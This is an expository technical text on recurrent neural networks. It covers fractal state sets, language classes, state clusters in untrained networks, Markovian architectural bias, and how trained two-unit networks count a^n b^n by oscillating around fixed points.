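Pollack wanted to explain how a network could go beyond regular languages, which Chomsky had argued in 1956 are inadequate for describing the syntax of natural languages. A clause inside a clause, for example, calls for a memory that works like a stack. Pollack proposed that the language class depends on where the decision function cuts the attractor that the states approach as strings get longer:

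- If the cut falls between separate limit points or cycles, the language is regular.
- If it passes through a self-similar region, the language is context-free.
- If it passes through a chaotic region, where the state never repeats and small differences grow, the language is context-sensitive.

Context-sensitive languages form the class above the context-free languages. The machines that accept them can use memory proportional to the length of the input, which is enough to recognize a^n b^n c^n.

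The trained parity network fits the regular case, since its cut separates the two states of a cycle. Pollack's example of the context-free case was the parenthesis recognizer. For the chaotic case, he cited the physicists Crutchfield and Young, who had found that systems at the onset of chaos generate symbol sequences too complex for a regular grammar. He presented all this as a hypothesis and wrote that it implied six theorems, which others would have to prove or disprove.

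### Blair and Pollack's test for regularity

Pollack's cube count could not show whether a network's language was regular, because it did not merge states that behave alike. Blair and Pollack designed a procedure that merges them. They divide the reachable states into those the network accepts and those it rejects. They then split any group whose members go to different groups on the same symbol, until no such group remains. The final groups are the states of a finite automaton that accepts exactly the strings the network accepts.

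In the parenthesis recognizer, the splitting never ends. The first round separates the state 1 from all the others. The second splits off 1/2, because ")" takes it to 1, and the third splits off 1/4, because ")" takes it to 1/2. Every round produces one more group. In the Cantor set example, suppose the recognizer accepts when x is above 1/2. The symbol 1 always leads to the right third and the symbol 0 to the left third, so the procedure stops immediately with two groups. The language consists of the strings that end in 1.

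Blair and Pollack could not apply the procedure directly to a continuous space, so they rounded the states to a grid, which always leads to a finite automaton. They ran the procedure on a 200 × 200 grid and a 500 × 500 grid. They judged the language to be regular if both runs gave an automaton of the same size, and non-regular if the finer grid gave a much larger one.

Their networks had two state units and 17 adjustable parameters, including the starting state. They trained them on Tomita's strings, propagating errors back through the whole string, whereas Pollack's method went back only one step. The table gives the number of automaton states.

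| Network | Smallest automaton (Tomita) | 200 × 200 grid | 500 × 500 grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Language 2 | 3 | 341 | 881 |
| Language 3 | 5 | 272 | 808 |
| Language 4, epoch 200 | 4 | 2,052 | 7,248 |
| Language 4, epoch 400 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Language 5 | 4 | 21 | 7 |
| Language 6, epoch 200 | 3 | 7,123 | 39,200 |
| Language 6, epoch 600 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Language 7 | 5 | 264 | 806 |

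All seven networks fitted their training strings, but when they first did so, five seemed to have a non-regular language. With further training, the networks for languages 4 and 6 became regular and reached the smallest possible number of states. The other three were still non-regular after 10,000 epochs. For language 4, the change happened between epochs 371 and 372, when the weights moved by only 0.004. Before this step, the procedure produced automata of up to 2,564 states on the finer grid. Afterwards, it produced Tomita's four-state automaton.

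The appearance of a state set can be misleading. The states of the network for language 5 look like scattered points with no obvious clusters, yet the finer grid gave only seven automaton states. The coarser grid gave 21, so rounding can make an automaton look larger than it is, and some of the networks that appear non-regular might turn out to be regular on a still finer grid. Blair and Pollack call their results strong empirical evidence, not a proof. A general method of proof may not exist, because Moore showed no algorithm can decide whether the language of an arbitrary linear recognizer with integer coefficients is regular. His theorem does not cover the sigmoid-like units in these networks, but they are unlikely to make the problem easier.

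These results support Pollack's claim that trained networks can recognize non-regular languages, but give little reason to think that this improved the networks' performance, since all seven target languages were regular. Blair and Pollack's explanation is that a small network can fit a few training strings more easily with a non-regular language than with the smallest automaton. They did not show that any of the non-regular languages was context-free.

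### Storing a stack in a fractal

The idea that a fractal can hold a stack has much better support, because Moore and Tabor both proved versions of it. Moore stores the whole stack in one number q. With two stack symbols, his method allows the following maps:

push 1: q → 0.1q + 0.45

push 2: q → 0.1q + 0.9

Popping a symbol applies the inverse of its push map. Starting from 0, pushing 1 gives 0.45 and then pushing 2 gives 0.945. Popping 2 returns q to 0.45, and popping 1 returns it to 0. If the machine pops 1 while 2 is on top, q jumps from 0.945 to 4.95. Legal moves keep q between 0 and 1, and the gaps between the stored values are wide enough that every illegal pop takes q well outside this range. A second variable records the largest absolute value q has reached, so the mistake remains detectable after later moves.

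The possible values of q lie in a set like the Cantor set, and the most recent symbol determines which of the set's largest parts contains q. Moore proved that recognizers with piecewise-linear maps, which can follow different linear rules in different parts of the space, can accept every language that a deterministic pushdown automaton accepts. If the recognizer can also choose freely among several maps for the same symbol, it can accept every context-free language.

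Tabor spreads the stack over several dimensions. One example uses abcd strings that can have further abcd strings nested inside them. The state is a point in the plane that starts at (1/2, 1/2). The symbol a halves both coordinates and then adds 1/2 to the first, and b subtracts 1/2 from the first. The symbol c adds 1/2 to the second, and d subtracts 1/2 from the second and then doubles both. The string abcd takes the state through (3/4, 1/4), (1/4, 1/4) and (1/4, 3/4) and back to (1/2, 1/2).

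Now suppose another abcd begins right after the first a, as in aabcdbcd. The state is then at (3/4, 1/4), and the inner string takes it through (7/8, 1/8), (3/8, 1/8) and (3/8, 5/8), then back to (3/4, 1/4). The state traces the same triangle at half the size and ends where it began, so the outer string can continue as it would have without the inner one. All the states lie on a fractal called the Sierpinski triangle. The automaton also checks which part of the triangle the state is in and allows only the symbols that can legally come next.

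Tabor proved that automata of this kind accept exactly the context-free languages. With a separate dimension for each stack symbol, a larger stack alphabet requires no extra precision, but the required precision still grows exponentially with nesting depth.

### Why the geometry does not determine the class

These constructions show that a self-similar state set can support a context-free language. Pollack's hypothesis is stronger: the location of the cut determines the language class. The examples already discussed make this doubtful. The Cantor set has a dimension of 0.63, and a cut through its central gap gives a regular language. The parenthesis recognizer's states have dimension 0, because the number of intervals needed to cover them grows only logarithmically as the intervals shrink. Its cut also falls in a gap, between 1/2 and 1, but its language is not regular. The language class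 depends on how the maps later carry states across the cut, as in Blair and Pollack's procedure. The dimension of 1.4 that Pollack measured for language 7 is therefore weak evidence of that network's language class.

A result of Moore's also contradicts the claim about the chaotic case. In his example, the alphabet has a single symbol, which applies x → 2x modulo 1, and the recognizer accepts if x is at least 1/2. Each step removes the first binary digit of x, so the recognizer accepts a string of length t exactly when digit t + 1 of the starting state is 1. With the same map and threshold, every language over this alphabet therefore has a starting state that produces it, including languages that no computer program can decide, which are far outside the context-sensitive class. If the starting state is rational, its digits eventually repeat and the language is regular, so the extra power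 comes entirely from the infinitely many digits of the starting state.

Neither chaos nor fractals are needed to recognize a language that is not context-free. In another of Moore's examples, the only symbol rotates the plane by an irrational fraction of a full turn, so the states fill a circle evenly, and the recognizer accepts if the state is in the upper half. The language is not context-free because membership never becomes periodic in the length of the string, as it must for any context-free language over one symbol.

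Tabor found a similar problem within the self-similar case. He generalized a recognizer for l^n r^n, in which l halves a number and r doubles it, by allowing any factor m_L below 1 for l and any factor m_R above 1 for r. The recognizer accepts n l's followed by just enough r's to bring the number back to 1 or more. This takes qn r's, rounded up, where q = −ln m_L / ln m_R. With factors of 1/4 and 2, for instance, q is 2 and the language is l^n r^(2n). The language is context-free exactly when q is rational. Every rational number has irrational numbers arbitrarily close to it, so an arbitrarily small change in a weight can change the language class, even though the states and the cut look practically the same.

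### Evidence from trained networks

Moore's and Tabor's constructions use weights chosen by hand, and Tabor writes that networks had so far learned only very simple context-free languages. Wiles, Blair and Bodén, in *Representation Beyond Finite States*, suggest two kinds of evidence that trained networks go beyond finite automata. A network trained on a context-free language could generalize to more deeply nested strings, or a network trained on a regular language could show a bias toward non-regular ones. Blair and Pollack's results are of the second kind. Generalization to deeper nesting would be more convincing, because the network would have to use its extra states for the task.

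*Fractal Analysis Illuminates the Form of Connectionist Structural Gradualness* (2013) reports that networks trained on languages that need infinitely many states tend to form fractal encodings. Most earlier evidence came from counting languages such as a^n b^n, so the paper examines two networks trained on harder patterns, including mirror recursion, where the second half of a string reverses the first. A counter needs one more state for each level of depth, but in mirror recursion over two symbols, the number of possible stacks doubles at each level.

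Gradient descent will practically never find weights that make Tabor's q exactly 1, as l^n r^n requires, but it doesn't have to, because nearby weights can give the same answers on short strings. With q = 0.99, the recognizer requires the correct number of r's up to n = 99 and first goes wrong at n = 100, where it accepts after 99 r's. Tabor's own example of a nearby value, q = 1.01, doesn't work, because rounding up already requires two r's after a single l. Tabor considered it an advantage for learning that a small change in the weights changes the language only a little on the strings that are likely to occur, even when it changes the language class.

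## State clusters that exist before training

The hidden states of a recurrent network already form some clusters when its weights are random, before any training. In the late 1980s, researchers often used cluster analysis to study trained networks. They recorded the hidden activations after many strings and drew a tree that joined the closest states first. If the groups matched the states of an automaton, researchers took the match as a sign that the network had learned that automaton.

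Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland (1988), in *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks*, trained an SRN with three hidden units to predict the next letter in strings from the Reber grammar. This is a small automaton that the psychologist Arthur Reber had used to study how people learn artificial languages:

| Node | Possible next letters |
|---|---|
| start | T (to node 1) or P (to node 2) |
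| 1 | S (stay at 1) or X (to 3) |
| 2 | T (stay at 2) or V (to 4) |
| 3 | X (to 2) or S (to 5) |
| 4 | P (to 3) or V (to 5) |
| 5 | end of string |

Every letter appears twice in the table and leads to a different node each time, so the last letter alone is not enough for a correct prediction. After 60,000 training strings, the network accepted every grammatical string in a random test set of 70,000 and rejected all the others. Its cluster tree grouped the states by node, regardless of the last letter.

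They then followed the tree through training on a simplified version of the grammar. At epoch 0, before any learning, the states already formed one cluster per letter, each subdivided by the letters that came before. After 100 epochs these subdivisions had almost disappeared, and letters with similar successors had moved together. By about epoch 700 the network clearly separated the two uses of the same letter. In a footnote to the longer report *Encoding Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks* (1989), they attribute the information about earlier letters to the recurrent architecture rather than to back-propagation.

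### Kolen's random networks

Kolen (1994), in *The Origin of Clusters in Recurrent Neural Network State Space*, used an untrained two-unit network with weights drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. As in any SRN, the maps for the five letters shared one weight matrix. He ran all Reber strings of up to eight letters through it and built a cluster tree of the states, which fell into groups according to the last two letters.

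In the Reber grammar, the last two letters determine the node. For example, X always leads to node 3 after T or S and to node 2 after X or P. Anyone who labeled the random network's clusters could therefore match each one to a node, although the network had not been trained. A random second-order network, with a separate matrix for each letter, produced the same kind of hierarchy. Kolen concluded that the most cited discovery about trained recurrent networks was a property that did not depend on training.

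This is right about clusters in general, but I would not extend it to the tree of the trained three-unit network, which grouped states by node rather than by letter. Kolen lists the weights of his random network, so the distances between its states can be calculated. The states after TS and TXS are only about 0.04 apart because both strings end in S, although TS is at node 1 and TXS is complete. The states after TXS and PVV are about 0.5 apart, although both strings are complete. In the trained network all complete strings were in one cluster, so training must have changed the arrangement.

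The evidence is weaker for a network with 15 hidden units. The network learned the task equally well, but only nodes 4 and 5 had a single cluster each. The states for the other three nodes were still divided by the last letter or path, much as they would be without training.

### Why a shared ending brings states together

Kolen's explanation is that each input map shrinks the state space. For a contraction f, there is a constant C below 1 such that

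|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ C · |x − y|

for any two states x and y. Suppose that all the input maps satisfy this with the same C. Take two different histories that end in the same k symbols. Just before the shared ending, the two states can be anywhere in the state space. With N units, each between 0 and 1, they are at most √N apart, the length of the diagonal of an N-dimensional cube. Each shared symbol then applies the same map to both states and multiplies the largest possible distance by C. At the end, the distance is at most

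C^k · √N

For N = 16 and C = 0.5, the bound is 4 before the shared ending, 0.5 after three shared symbols, 0.125 after five and about 0.004 after ten. The most recent symbol therefore has the largest effect on the state's position, as in the Cantor set.

Small recurrent weights guarantee the contraction. One step of the network multiplies the state by the weight matrix W, adds a constant and applies the sigmoid to each unit. Multiplying by W stretches the distance between two states by at most W's largest singular value, and adding the constant doesn't change it. The sigmoid's slope is at most 1/4, so applying it shrinks the distance by at least a factor of four. C is therefore at most a quarter of the largest singular value, and every map is a contraction if that value is below 4. For a single unit, this is the earlier condition that the weight lie between −4 and 4.

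Kolen's matrix has a largest singular value of about 1.09, so C is at most 0.27. Two histories that share their last two letters lead to states within 0.11 of each other, and two that share their last three lead to states within 0.03. Each map also shrinks the unit square to less than 1% of its area.

Contraction explains why states with the same ending are close together, but clusters are visible only if states with different endings are far enough apart. That distance depends on the input weights. If they are tiny, all the maps are nearly the same and their images overlap. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues noted that the distances in their untrained network were small for this reason, and Kolen suspected that much of a network's learning time passes before the maps separate.

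### A Markov model in the untrained network

*Toward a Connectionist Model of Recursion in Human Linguistic Performance* (Christiansen and Chater, 1999) compared hidden states before and after training and found useful structure in both. It called the structure in untrained networks "architectural bias". The contraction bound suggests that this bias is useful in practice, because the next symbol often depends mainly on the few before it.

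A Markov model of order L predicts the next symbol from its context, the last L symbols. The number of possible contexts grows exponentially with L. With an alphabet of four symbols and L = 5 there are 1,024, and many of them will be rare or missing in a training sequence of a few thousand symbols. A variable-length Markov model uses fewer contexts by looking further back only where this noticeably changes the prediction.

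Tiňo, Čerňanský and Beňušková (2004), in *Markovian Architectural Bias of Recurrent Neural Networks*, showed how to get a similar model out of an untrained network. They call it a neural prediction machine and build it as follows:

1. Run the training sequence through the network, with its weights fixed, and record every state.
2. Use K-means clustering to choose M centers among these states. Each state belongs to the nearest center.
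3. Run the sequence again and count how often each symbol follows a state in each cluster.
4. Turn the counts into probabilities. With A symbols in the alphabet, the probability of symbol a in cluster i is (1/A + N(i,a)) / (1 + Σ_b N(i,b)), where N(i,a) is the number of times a came next.

The added 1/A keeps unseen symbols from getting probability zero. If the counts for four symbols are 6, 2, 0 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.69, 0.25, 0.03 and 0.03. To predict a new sequence, the machine keeps updating the network's continuous state and looks up the probabilities of the cluster that state falls in. The machine replaces only the network's output layer, whereas an extracted automaton also replaces the dynamics.

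In a contracting network, these clusters act as contexts of variable length. K-means puts more centers where states are dense, which is where many histories share a long ending. The clusters there are small, so they distinguish histories by symbols further back. However, k-means cannot check whether the longer context improves the prediction, as a variable-length Markov model does before extending a context.

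### How much training added

The experiments used SRNs with 16 hidden units and initial weights between −0.5 and 0.5. A random 16 × 16 matrix with such entries usually has a largest singular value a little above 2, so C is just over 0.5. The network results are averages over ten runs, and all the models could use up to 300 contexts or clusters.

The first dataset came from a laser in a chaotic regime. Tiňo and colleagues took 10,000 successive changes in its intensity and replaced each with one of four symbols, for a large or small rise or fall. They used the first 8,000 for training and the rest for testing. A few recent symbols usually predict the next one well, but predicting some stretches requires a longer memory.

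The second dataset consisted of strings such as 1243 and 122443, joined end to end. The first half of each string contains 1s and 2s in any order, and the second half closes them in reverse order, with a 3 for each 1 and a 4 for each 2. This is a context-free language with unlimited nesting, so no model with a fixed memory can predict it perfectly. Even a perfect model has to guess the symbols in the first half and where the second half begins.

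The loss is the average of −log_4 p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the symbol that came next. Assigning equal probability to all four symbols gives a loss of 1, and perfect prediction gives 0.

| Model | Laser | Recursive language |
|---|---|---|
| Variable-length Markov model | 0.20 | 0.62 |
| Prediction machine, untrained network | 0.17 | 0.68 |
| Trained network | 0.14 | 0.52 |
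| Prediction machine, trained network | 0.14 | 0.51 |
| Estimated best possible | – | 0.477 |

On the laser data, training the recurrent weights improved prediction very little. Random weights with a table of counts had a loss of 0.17, which corresponds to a typical probability of 0.79 for the correct symbol. The trained network had a loss of 0.14, which corresponds to 0.82. Without this comparison, a reader might overestimate how much the network learned about the laser from training.

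On the recursive language, training closed about four fifths of the gap between the untrained machine and the estimated optimum. The trained network also clearly beat the variable-length Markov model, so here it had learned something that recent symbols alone don't provide.

Only the network's weights are untrained. The prediction machine still learns from the training sequence by choosing up to 300 clusters and estimating a set of probabilities for each. Its score therefore measures how much of the relevant history the random state preserves in a usable form. This score is the right comparison for claims about what the hidden states have learned, but it doesn't mean that the random network could make these predictions through its own output layer.

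Echo state networks apply the same approach in practice, keeping the random recurrent weights fixed and training only the output layer, usually by linear regression.

### Bounds on the fractal dimension

Contraction also limits how complicated the state set can be. Tiňo and Hammer (2003), in *Architectural Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, derived bounds on its fractal dimension D. If any of A symbols can come next, the simplest version is

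ln A / ln(1/r_min) ≤ D ≤ ln A / ln(1/r_max)

Here each map multiplies the distance between any two states by a factor between r_min and r_max, where r_max is below 1. The lower bound also requires the maps for different symbols to send the state space to non-overlapping regions. For the two maps that generate the Cantor set, r_min and r_max are both 1/3, so both bounds equal ln 2 / ln 3, or about 0.63.

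If the strings come from an automaton, ln A is replaced by the entropy of the automaton's language, the rate at which the number of possible strings grows with their length. In Kolen's random network, letters in arbitrary order give an upper bound of ln 5 / ln(1/0.273), or about 1.24. Strings from the Reber grammar allow at most two letters at each step, which lowers the bound to about 0.53. The input grammar thus affects the network's geometry even without training.

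Tiňo and Hammer tested the theoretical bounds with random five-unit networks that read random sequences of four symbols. The average dimension they measured from 10,000 states per network fell between the bounds. Mayer and Obst (2022) built on the same observation in *Analyzing Echo-state Networks Using Fractal Dimension* to study and tune the random part of echo state networks.

A fractal state set in Pollack's recognizers is therefore no more evidence of learning than a set of clusters is. The bounds may not apply to his trained networks, since Blair and Pollack found that the maps in similar networks were generally not contractions. Tiňo and Hammer say their theory describes early training, before bifurcations complicate the dynamics.

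### What contraction rules out

This memory fades without training to preserve it. With C = 0.5 and 16 units, the symbols before the last nine always shift the state by less than 0.01 in total. *Recurrent Neural Networks with Small Weights Implement Definite Memory Machines* (Hammer and Tiño, 2003) proves the general result. Any contracting network can be approximated as closely as desired, on strings of any length, by a definite memory machine, whose output depends only on the last L symbols for some fixed L. Conversely, a contracting network can simulate any definite memory machine.

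This is enough to recognize strings that end in 1, but not to compute parity. A 1 at the start of a string changes the correct answer however many 0s follow, but in a contracting network the states reached with and without that 1 converge as more 0s are read. Pollack's network therefore had to leave the contracting regime, as must any network that has to retain information about an early symbol indefinitely.

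Contraction also makes that harder to learn. A small change in the state k steps ago now has an effect at most C^k times its original size, and the error signal that training sends back shrinks by the same factor. For C = 0.5 and k = 10, this factor is about 0.001. A value of C closer to 1 helps. At C = 0.95, the bound takes about 117 symbols to fall below 0.01, compared with nine at C = 0.5. Dubinin and Effenberger (2024) cite work showing that networks near the boundary between stable and unstable dynamics have a long fading memory and pass gradients back efficiently.

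The restriction does have a statistical advantage. If a machine uses only the last five symbols of a string, and the alphabet has four symbols, it has only 1,024 full-length contexts to learn, however long the strings are. Hammer and Tiño proved that networks with a fixed contraction factor can learn from a limited number of examples whatever the distribution of the inputs, which is not true of recurrent networks in general.

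Large weights can break the guarantee. The unit with w = 10 and b = −5 from the first section has two stable values, and states that start at 0.4 and 0.6 never converge under the same input. Adding units can also break it. Kolen's weights gave strong contraction with two units, but the weight matrix of a 16-unit network drawn from the same distribution would typically have a largest singular value above 7, well over the limit of 4. His demonstration therefore doesn't show that every random network behaves this way.

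But large weights don't always prevent contraction, because the limit of 4 assumes that the sigmoid is at its steepest. Tiňo and Hammer's condition uses the steepest slope that the units can reach while a given symbol is present. For example, with w = 8 and b = −10, the weighted sum stays between −10 and −2, where the sigmoid's slope is at most 0.105, so the map has C = 0.84. A strong input can therefore saturate a unit, pushing it onto the flat part of its curve, and erase most of its previous state.

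### Random networks as controls

Tiňo, Hammer and Bodén, in *Markovian bias of neural-based architectures with feedback connections*, conclude that a trained network should have to outperform both a variable-length Markov model and a prediction machine built from the same network before training. They note that Christiansen and Chater compared their trained networks with fixed-order Markov models, which are often weaker than variable-length ones. A network can outperform a weak baseline without having learned anything beyond what its architecture provides.

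The same kind of control is now used on transformers. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) tested sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a network's activations as combinations of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Researchers often judge these features by whether a language model can describe what activates them. Features from transformers with random weights scored about as well on this test as features from trained ones.

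The contraction bound can't explain this result, because a transformer does not carry its state forward through a repeated map. Some of the structure probably comes from the text itself, which even random layers partly preserve. Kolen's criticism still applies, because a feature or cluster that people can label may reflect the input and the architecture. Only a comparison with the untrained network can show how much of it training produced.

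## How a trained network counts by oscillating around fixed points

The effect of early symbols on a contracting network's state gradually fades, but the state after a run of identical symbols still depends on the run's length. Wiles and Elman trained a network that uses this dependence to count. As it reads a's, its state closes in on a fixed point in ever smaller swings. As it reads b's, the state moves away from a different fixed point in ever larger swings, and the size of the swings indicates when the string should end.

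### Twenty networks trained on a^n b^n

Each of their 20 networks had two hidden units, each connected to itself and to the other, with one input unit and one output unit per symbol. The networks had to predict the next symbol in a stream of strings joined end to end. The training set held 356 strings with n from 1 to 11. Most were short, with 129 copies of ab but only seven strings with n = 11. Wiles and Elman propagated errors back through eight steps and tested the networks on every n up to 30.

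No network can predict when the a's will stop, but after the first b only one continuation is correct. The network should predict b until the last b arrives, and then a, which begins the next string. A network that always predicts a repeat of the current symbol is wrong only when the symbol changes. The training set contained 1,149 b's and 356 string endings, so this shortcut is right after 69% of the b's without any counting.

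Many networks learned the shortcut. After one million training inputs, nine networks handled strings up to n = 7 and one reached n = 11, while the others just repeated the current symbol. After two million, four networks handled strings up to n = 12, slightly beyond the training range, and one reached n = 18. After three million, no network got past n = 11. Those that had generalized earlier had lost their solutions, and many had gone back to the shortcut. Further groups of 20 networks gave much the same results.

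Wiles and Elman report that their best network counted up to n = 18 in the abstract and results but n = 21 in the discussion, and they don't explain the difference. They also made small changes to the recurrent weights by hand, after which the network counted up to n = 85, so two hidden units can hold a much longer count than training produced.

### Oscillation instead of a rising count

Wiles and Elman had expected one of the hidden units to act as a counter, with an activation that rose (or fell) a little with every a. Rodriguez and Wiles, in *Recurrent Neural Networks Can Learn to Implement Symbol-Sensitive Counting*, give a simple linear example of such a counter. Each a applies x → x/2 + 1/2, and each b applies the inverse, x → 2x − 1. The string aaabbb takes x from 0 through 0.5, 0.75, 0.875, 0.75 and 0.5 and back to 0. (The paper prints the constant for b as 0.5, but the values it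 lists require 1.)

Both hidden units in the trained network instead oscillated, out of step with each other. Each resembled the single unit with a negative self-weight (the weight on the unit's own previous value).

Wiles and Elman plotted the curve of each hidden unit in the trained network, once for a's and once for b's. Each unit could produce clearly different values for only one of the two symbols. During the a's, one unit oscillated inward while the other was almost inactive. At the first b, the units switched roles, and the second began to oscillate outward. They compare this to winding up a spring and letting it unwind for the same number of steps.

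One unit can behave so differently because the input symbol shifts its effective bias. Take a unit with a self-weight of −6:

| Effective bias | Slope at the fixed point | Behavior |
|---|---|---|
| −6 | −0.01 | almost inactive |
| −1.05 | −0.7 | oscillates inward |
| −0.05 | −1 | on the border |
| 1.70 | −1.4 | oscillates outward |

Two such units, with suitable input weights, produce the shrinking swings for a and the growing swings for b. The connections between them must pass the count from one to the other.

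### A stable point for a and a saddle for b

The one-unit picture leaves out those connections, so Rodriguez, Wiles and Elman (1999), in *A recurrent neural network that learns to count*, linearized the full two-unit maps around their fixed points. The map for *a* has a stable fixed point, and the map for *b* has a saddle point.

An earlier report on the same task, *Representing the Structure of a Simple Context-Free Language* (1995), compares four networks. For each map, the table gives the eigenvalue with the largest absolute value:

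| Correct up to | Eigenvalue for a | Eigenvalue for b | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| n = 7 | 0.242 | 1.29 | 0.31 |
| n = 8 | 0.408 | 0.832 | 0.34 |
| n = 16 | −0.7095 | −1.455 | 1.03 |
| n = 25 | −0.637 | −1.536 | 0.98 |

The two weaker networks have positive eigenvalues and count roughly as Wiles and Elman had expected. In the network that reached n = 8, one unit's activation falls steadily during the a's and the other's during the b's. At n = 9, this network predicts the end of the string one b too early. Its map for b has no repelling point, so the report gives the eigenvalue at the point where the state moves most slowly.

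The two stronger networks oscillate, and in both the product is close to 1, so b's expand the swings at nearly the reciprocal of the rate at which a's shrink them. Bodén and Blair (2003), in *Learning the Dynamics of Embedded Clauses*, found the same relation in a larger sample. They trained second-order networks like Pollack's and examined 60 that counted by oscillation. The average eigenvalues were −0.68 for a and −1.42 for b, and the average product was 0.96. The sample contained only networks that could count up to n = 10, so it supports the claim that oscillating networks need roughly reciprocal rates to count, but not that such rates are enough.

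### Why the two rates must be reciprocal

The output weights define a straight line that divides the state space. The network predicts b when the state is on one side of the line and a when it is on the other. For every n, the state has to stay on the b side until the last b arrives and then cross the line.

Let α be the eigenvalue for a and β the eigenvalue for b. Each a multiplies the state's distance from the stable point by α, so n a's multiply it by α^n. The first b sends the state toward the saddle, and from then on each b multiplies its distance along the repelling direction by β. After n a's and m b's, that distance is

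K · α^n · β^m

where K is a constant that depends on the starting state and on the angles between the directions. At the end of a correct string m equals n, so the distance is K · (αβ)^n. If αβ = 1, the distance is K for every n, and one fixed line can mark the end of every string.

An expansion of 1/0.7, or about 1.43, would exactly reverse a contraction of 0.7. If the expansion is 1.40 instead, the product of the two rates is 0.98, so each matched pair of a and b reduces the distance by 2%. Ignoring signs for now, the distance after the last b is K · 0.98^n, and one b earlier it was smaller by a factor of 1.40. For very short strings, the line therefore has to separate distances of about K and K/1.40. Their midpoint on a logarithmic scale is K/√1.40, or about 0.845 K.

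| n | Distance after the last b | Past the line at 0.845 K? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.980 K | yes |
| 5 | 0.904 K | yes |
| 8 | 0.851 K | yes |
| 9 | 0.834 K | no |

At n = 9 the state falls just short of the line, and the network wrongly predicts a tenth b. A 2% mismatch therefore limits the count to n = 8.

An oscillating network is more tolerant than this because α and β are both negative. Their product is positive, so the last b leaves the state on the same side of the saddle whether n is odd or even. The b before it leaves the state on the opposite side, far from the line. The nearest earlier state on the same side comes two b's before the end, at a distance smaller by a factor of 1.40², or 1.96. With the line at K/1.40, the geometric mean of these two distances, the count first fails at n = 17. This extra margin may be one reason why, as Wiles and colleagues note, steadily rising or falling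 solutions typically generalize less well than oscillating ones.

For the two oscillating networks in the table of eigenvalues, the same estimate puts the first failure at n = 12 and n = 20, but they actually counted up to 16 and 25. The line need not lie exactly midway, and the linear approximation is accurate only near the fixed points, so the estimate gives little more than the right order of magnitude.

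It also suggests why small manual changes helped Wiles and Elman so much. With an expansion of about 1.4 and the line midway, counting to n = 18 requires the product to be within about 2% of 1, and counting to n = 85 requires it to be within about 0.4%.

### Passing the count from a to b

Matching rates only help if the b's start from the right place. Rodriguez, Wiles and Elman therefore add the condition that the stable point for a should lie on the line through the saddle in the saddle's attracting direction. The b's then carry the state toward the saddle along this line, and the only displacement in the repelling direction is the small one that depends on n.

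If the stable point lies slightly off the line, every string starts its b's with the same extra displacement, and each b multiplies this error by β. With β = −1.40, an error of 1% of K grows to 21% of K after nine b's and exceeds K after 14. In Bodén and Blair's 60 networks, the average distance between the stable point and the line was 0.00 to two decimal places.

Wiles and colleagues trace a network's activity as it reads a^8 b^8. During the a's, the two activations oscillate toward (0.44, 0.03). The first b moves the state near the saddle at (0.05, 0.41). The eigenvalue along the saddle's attracting direction is −0.349, so the remaining distance in that direction shrinks by almost two thirds with each step. The eigenvalue along the repelling direction is −1.36, close to the reciprocal of the a map's eigenvalue of −0.775. The swings in this direction grow until the eighth b carries the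 state across the output line.

When the rates match, the last b also leaves the state in nearly the same place for every n, so the run of a's in the next string always starts from there.

### Can the count be read from the state?

Wiles and Elman argue that nobody can read the exact count from the network's state while the a's are arriving, but that once the b's begin, one can tell how many more to expect. They compare the network to a child on a swing, since a glance does not reveal how many times the swing has gone back and forth.

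This is wrong if "state" means both hidden activations at full precision. With a starting deviation of 1 and a rate of −0.7, the deviations after one to six a's are −0.7, 0.49, −0.343, 0.240, −0.168 and 0.118. No value occurs twice. Anyone who knows the fixed point, the starting deviation and the rate can calculate the number of a's, n, from the deviation u as n = ln|u| / ln 0.7.

Any network that solves the task must reach a different state after the a's for each value of n. Its state is all it carries over from the a's to the b's, so if two values of n led to the same state, it would predict the same number of b's for both. Bodén and Blair accordingly write that the final state after the a's "identifies the a-count". The comparison with the swing is misleading because a glance shows the child's position but not the speed, whereas the two activations fully determine the network's next step.

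The network's state lies on one side of the fixed point after an odd number of a's and on the other side after an even number. No hidden unit rises steadily with the count, so a plot of the activations doesn't look like a counter. Reading the count from the state requires every string to start from nearly the same state, and it becomes harder as the states crowd together. If each a multiplies the deviation from the fixed point by −0.7, the deviation after 18 a's is only 0.16% of its initial size. Rodriguez and Elman (1999), in *Watching the Transients*, describe a similar network as a limited counter, in part because it loses information as its state approaches an attractor.

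The 1995 report calls the mechanism "coordinated trajectories". According to the report, these are neither a stack nor a counter but hold equivalent information for this task. Unlike a pushdown automaton, which has a stack separate from its finite set of control states, the network uses the same two numbers for both.

### Why training finds the solution and then loses it

To measure how long networks keep this solution, Tonkes and Wiles trained 100 of them on 10,000 strings each and tested them after every string. *Inductive Bias in Context-Free Language Learning* reports that only 13 of the networks ever predicted all strings up to n = 12 correctly, and none did so on more than 20 of its 10,000 tests.

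In *Learning to predict a context-free language*, Bodén, Wiles and colleagues looked for the cause in the weights. About 20% of their networks found a solution at some point, and 60% did with the best settings. They collected about 200 successful sets of weights, which fell into eight groups. All eight were forms of the same solution, because swapping the two hidden units, or replacing a unit's activation x with 1 − x, changes the weights but not the behavior.

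This solution lies next to a bifurcation. To count far, the network needs swings that shrink slowly during the a's and grow slowly during the b's, so the slope must be slightly above −1 for the unit that oscillates on a's and slightly below −1 for the unit that oscillates on b's. Pollack's network had to cross the same border at −1 to learn parity. If the slope for the a unit also falls below −1, its fixed point starts to repel, and during a long run of a's the unit settles into a two-step cycle that preserves only whether n is odd or even.

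Small changes in the weights matter even without a crossing. In the unit with a self-weight of −6, raising the bias from −1.05 to −1.00 changes the slope from −0.70 to about −0.714. This 2% change is the same size as the mismatch in the worked example.

Bodén and colleagues traced the weights during training and saw three phases. The weights first moved smoothly toward the region where many oscillations are possible, then began to fluctuate near its border. Finally, a large simultaneous change in a bias and an input weight moved the network out of the region. The fluctuations did not correlate with differences in length between consecutive strings, which suggests that they did not come from updating the weights after every string on a mixture of short and long strings. The error gradient near the border was also steep and irregular when they computed it over all strings from n = 1 to n =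 10 at once. Gradient descent takes steps in proportion to the gradient, so it makes extreme changes where the solution needs small ones.

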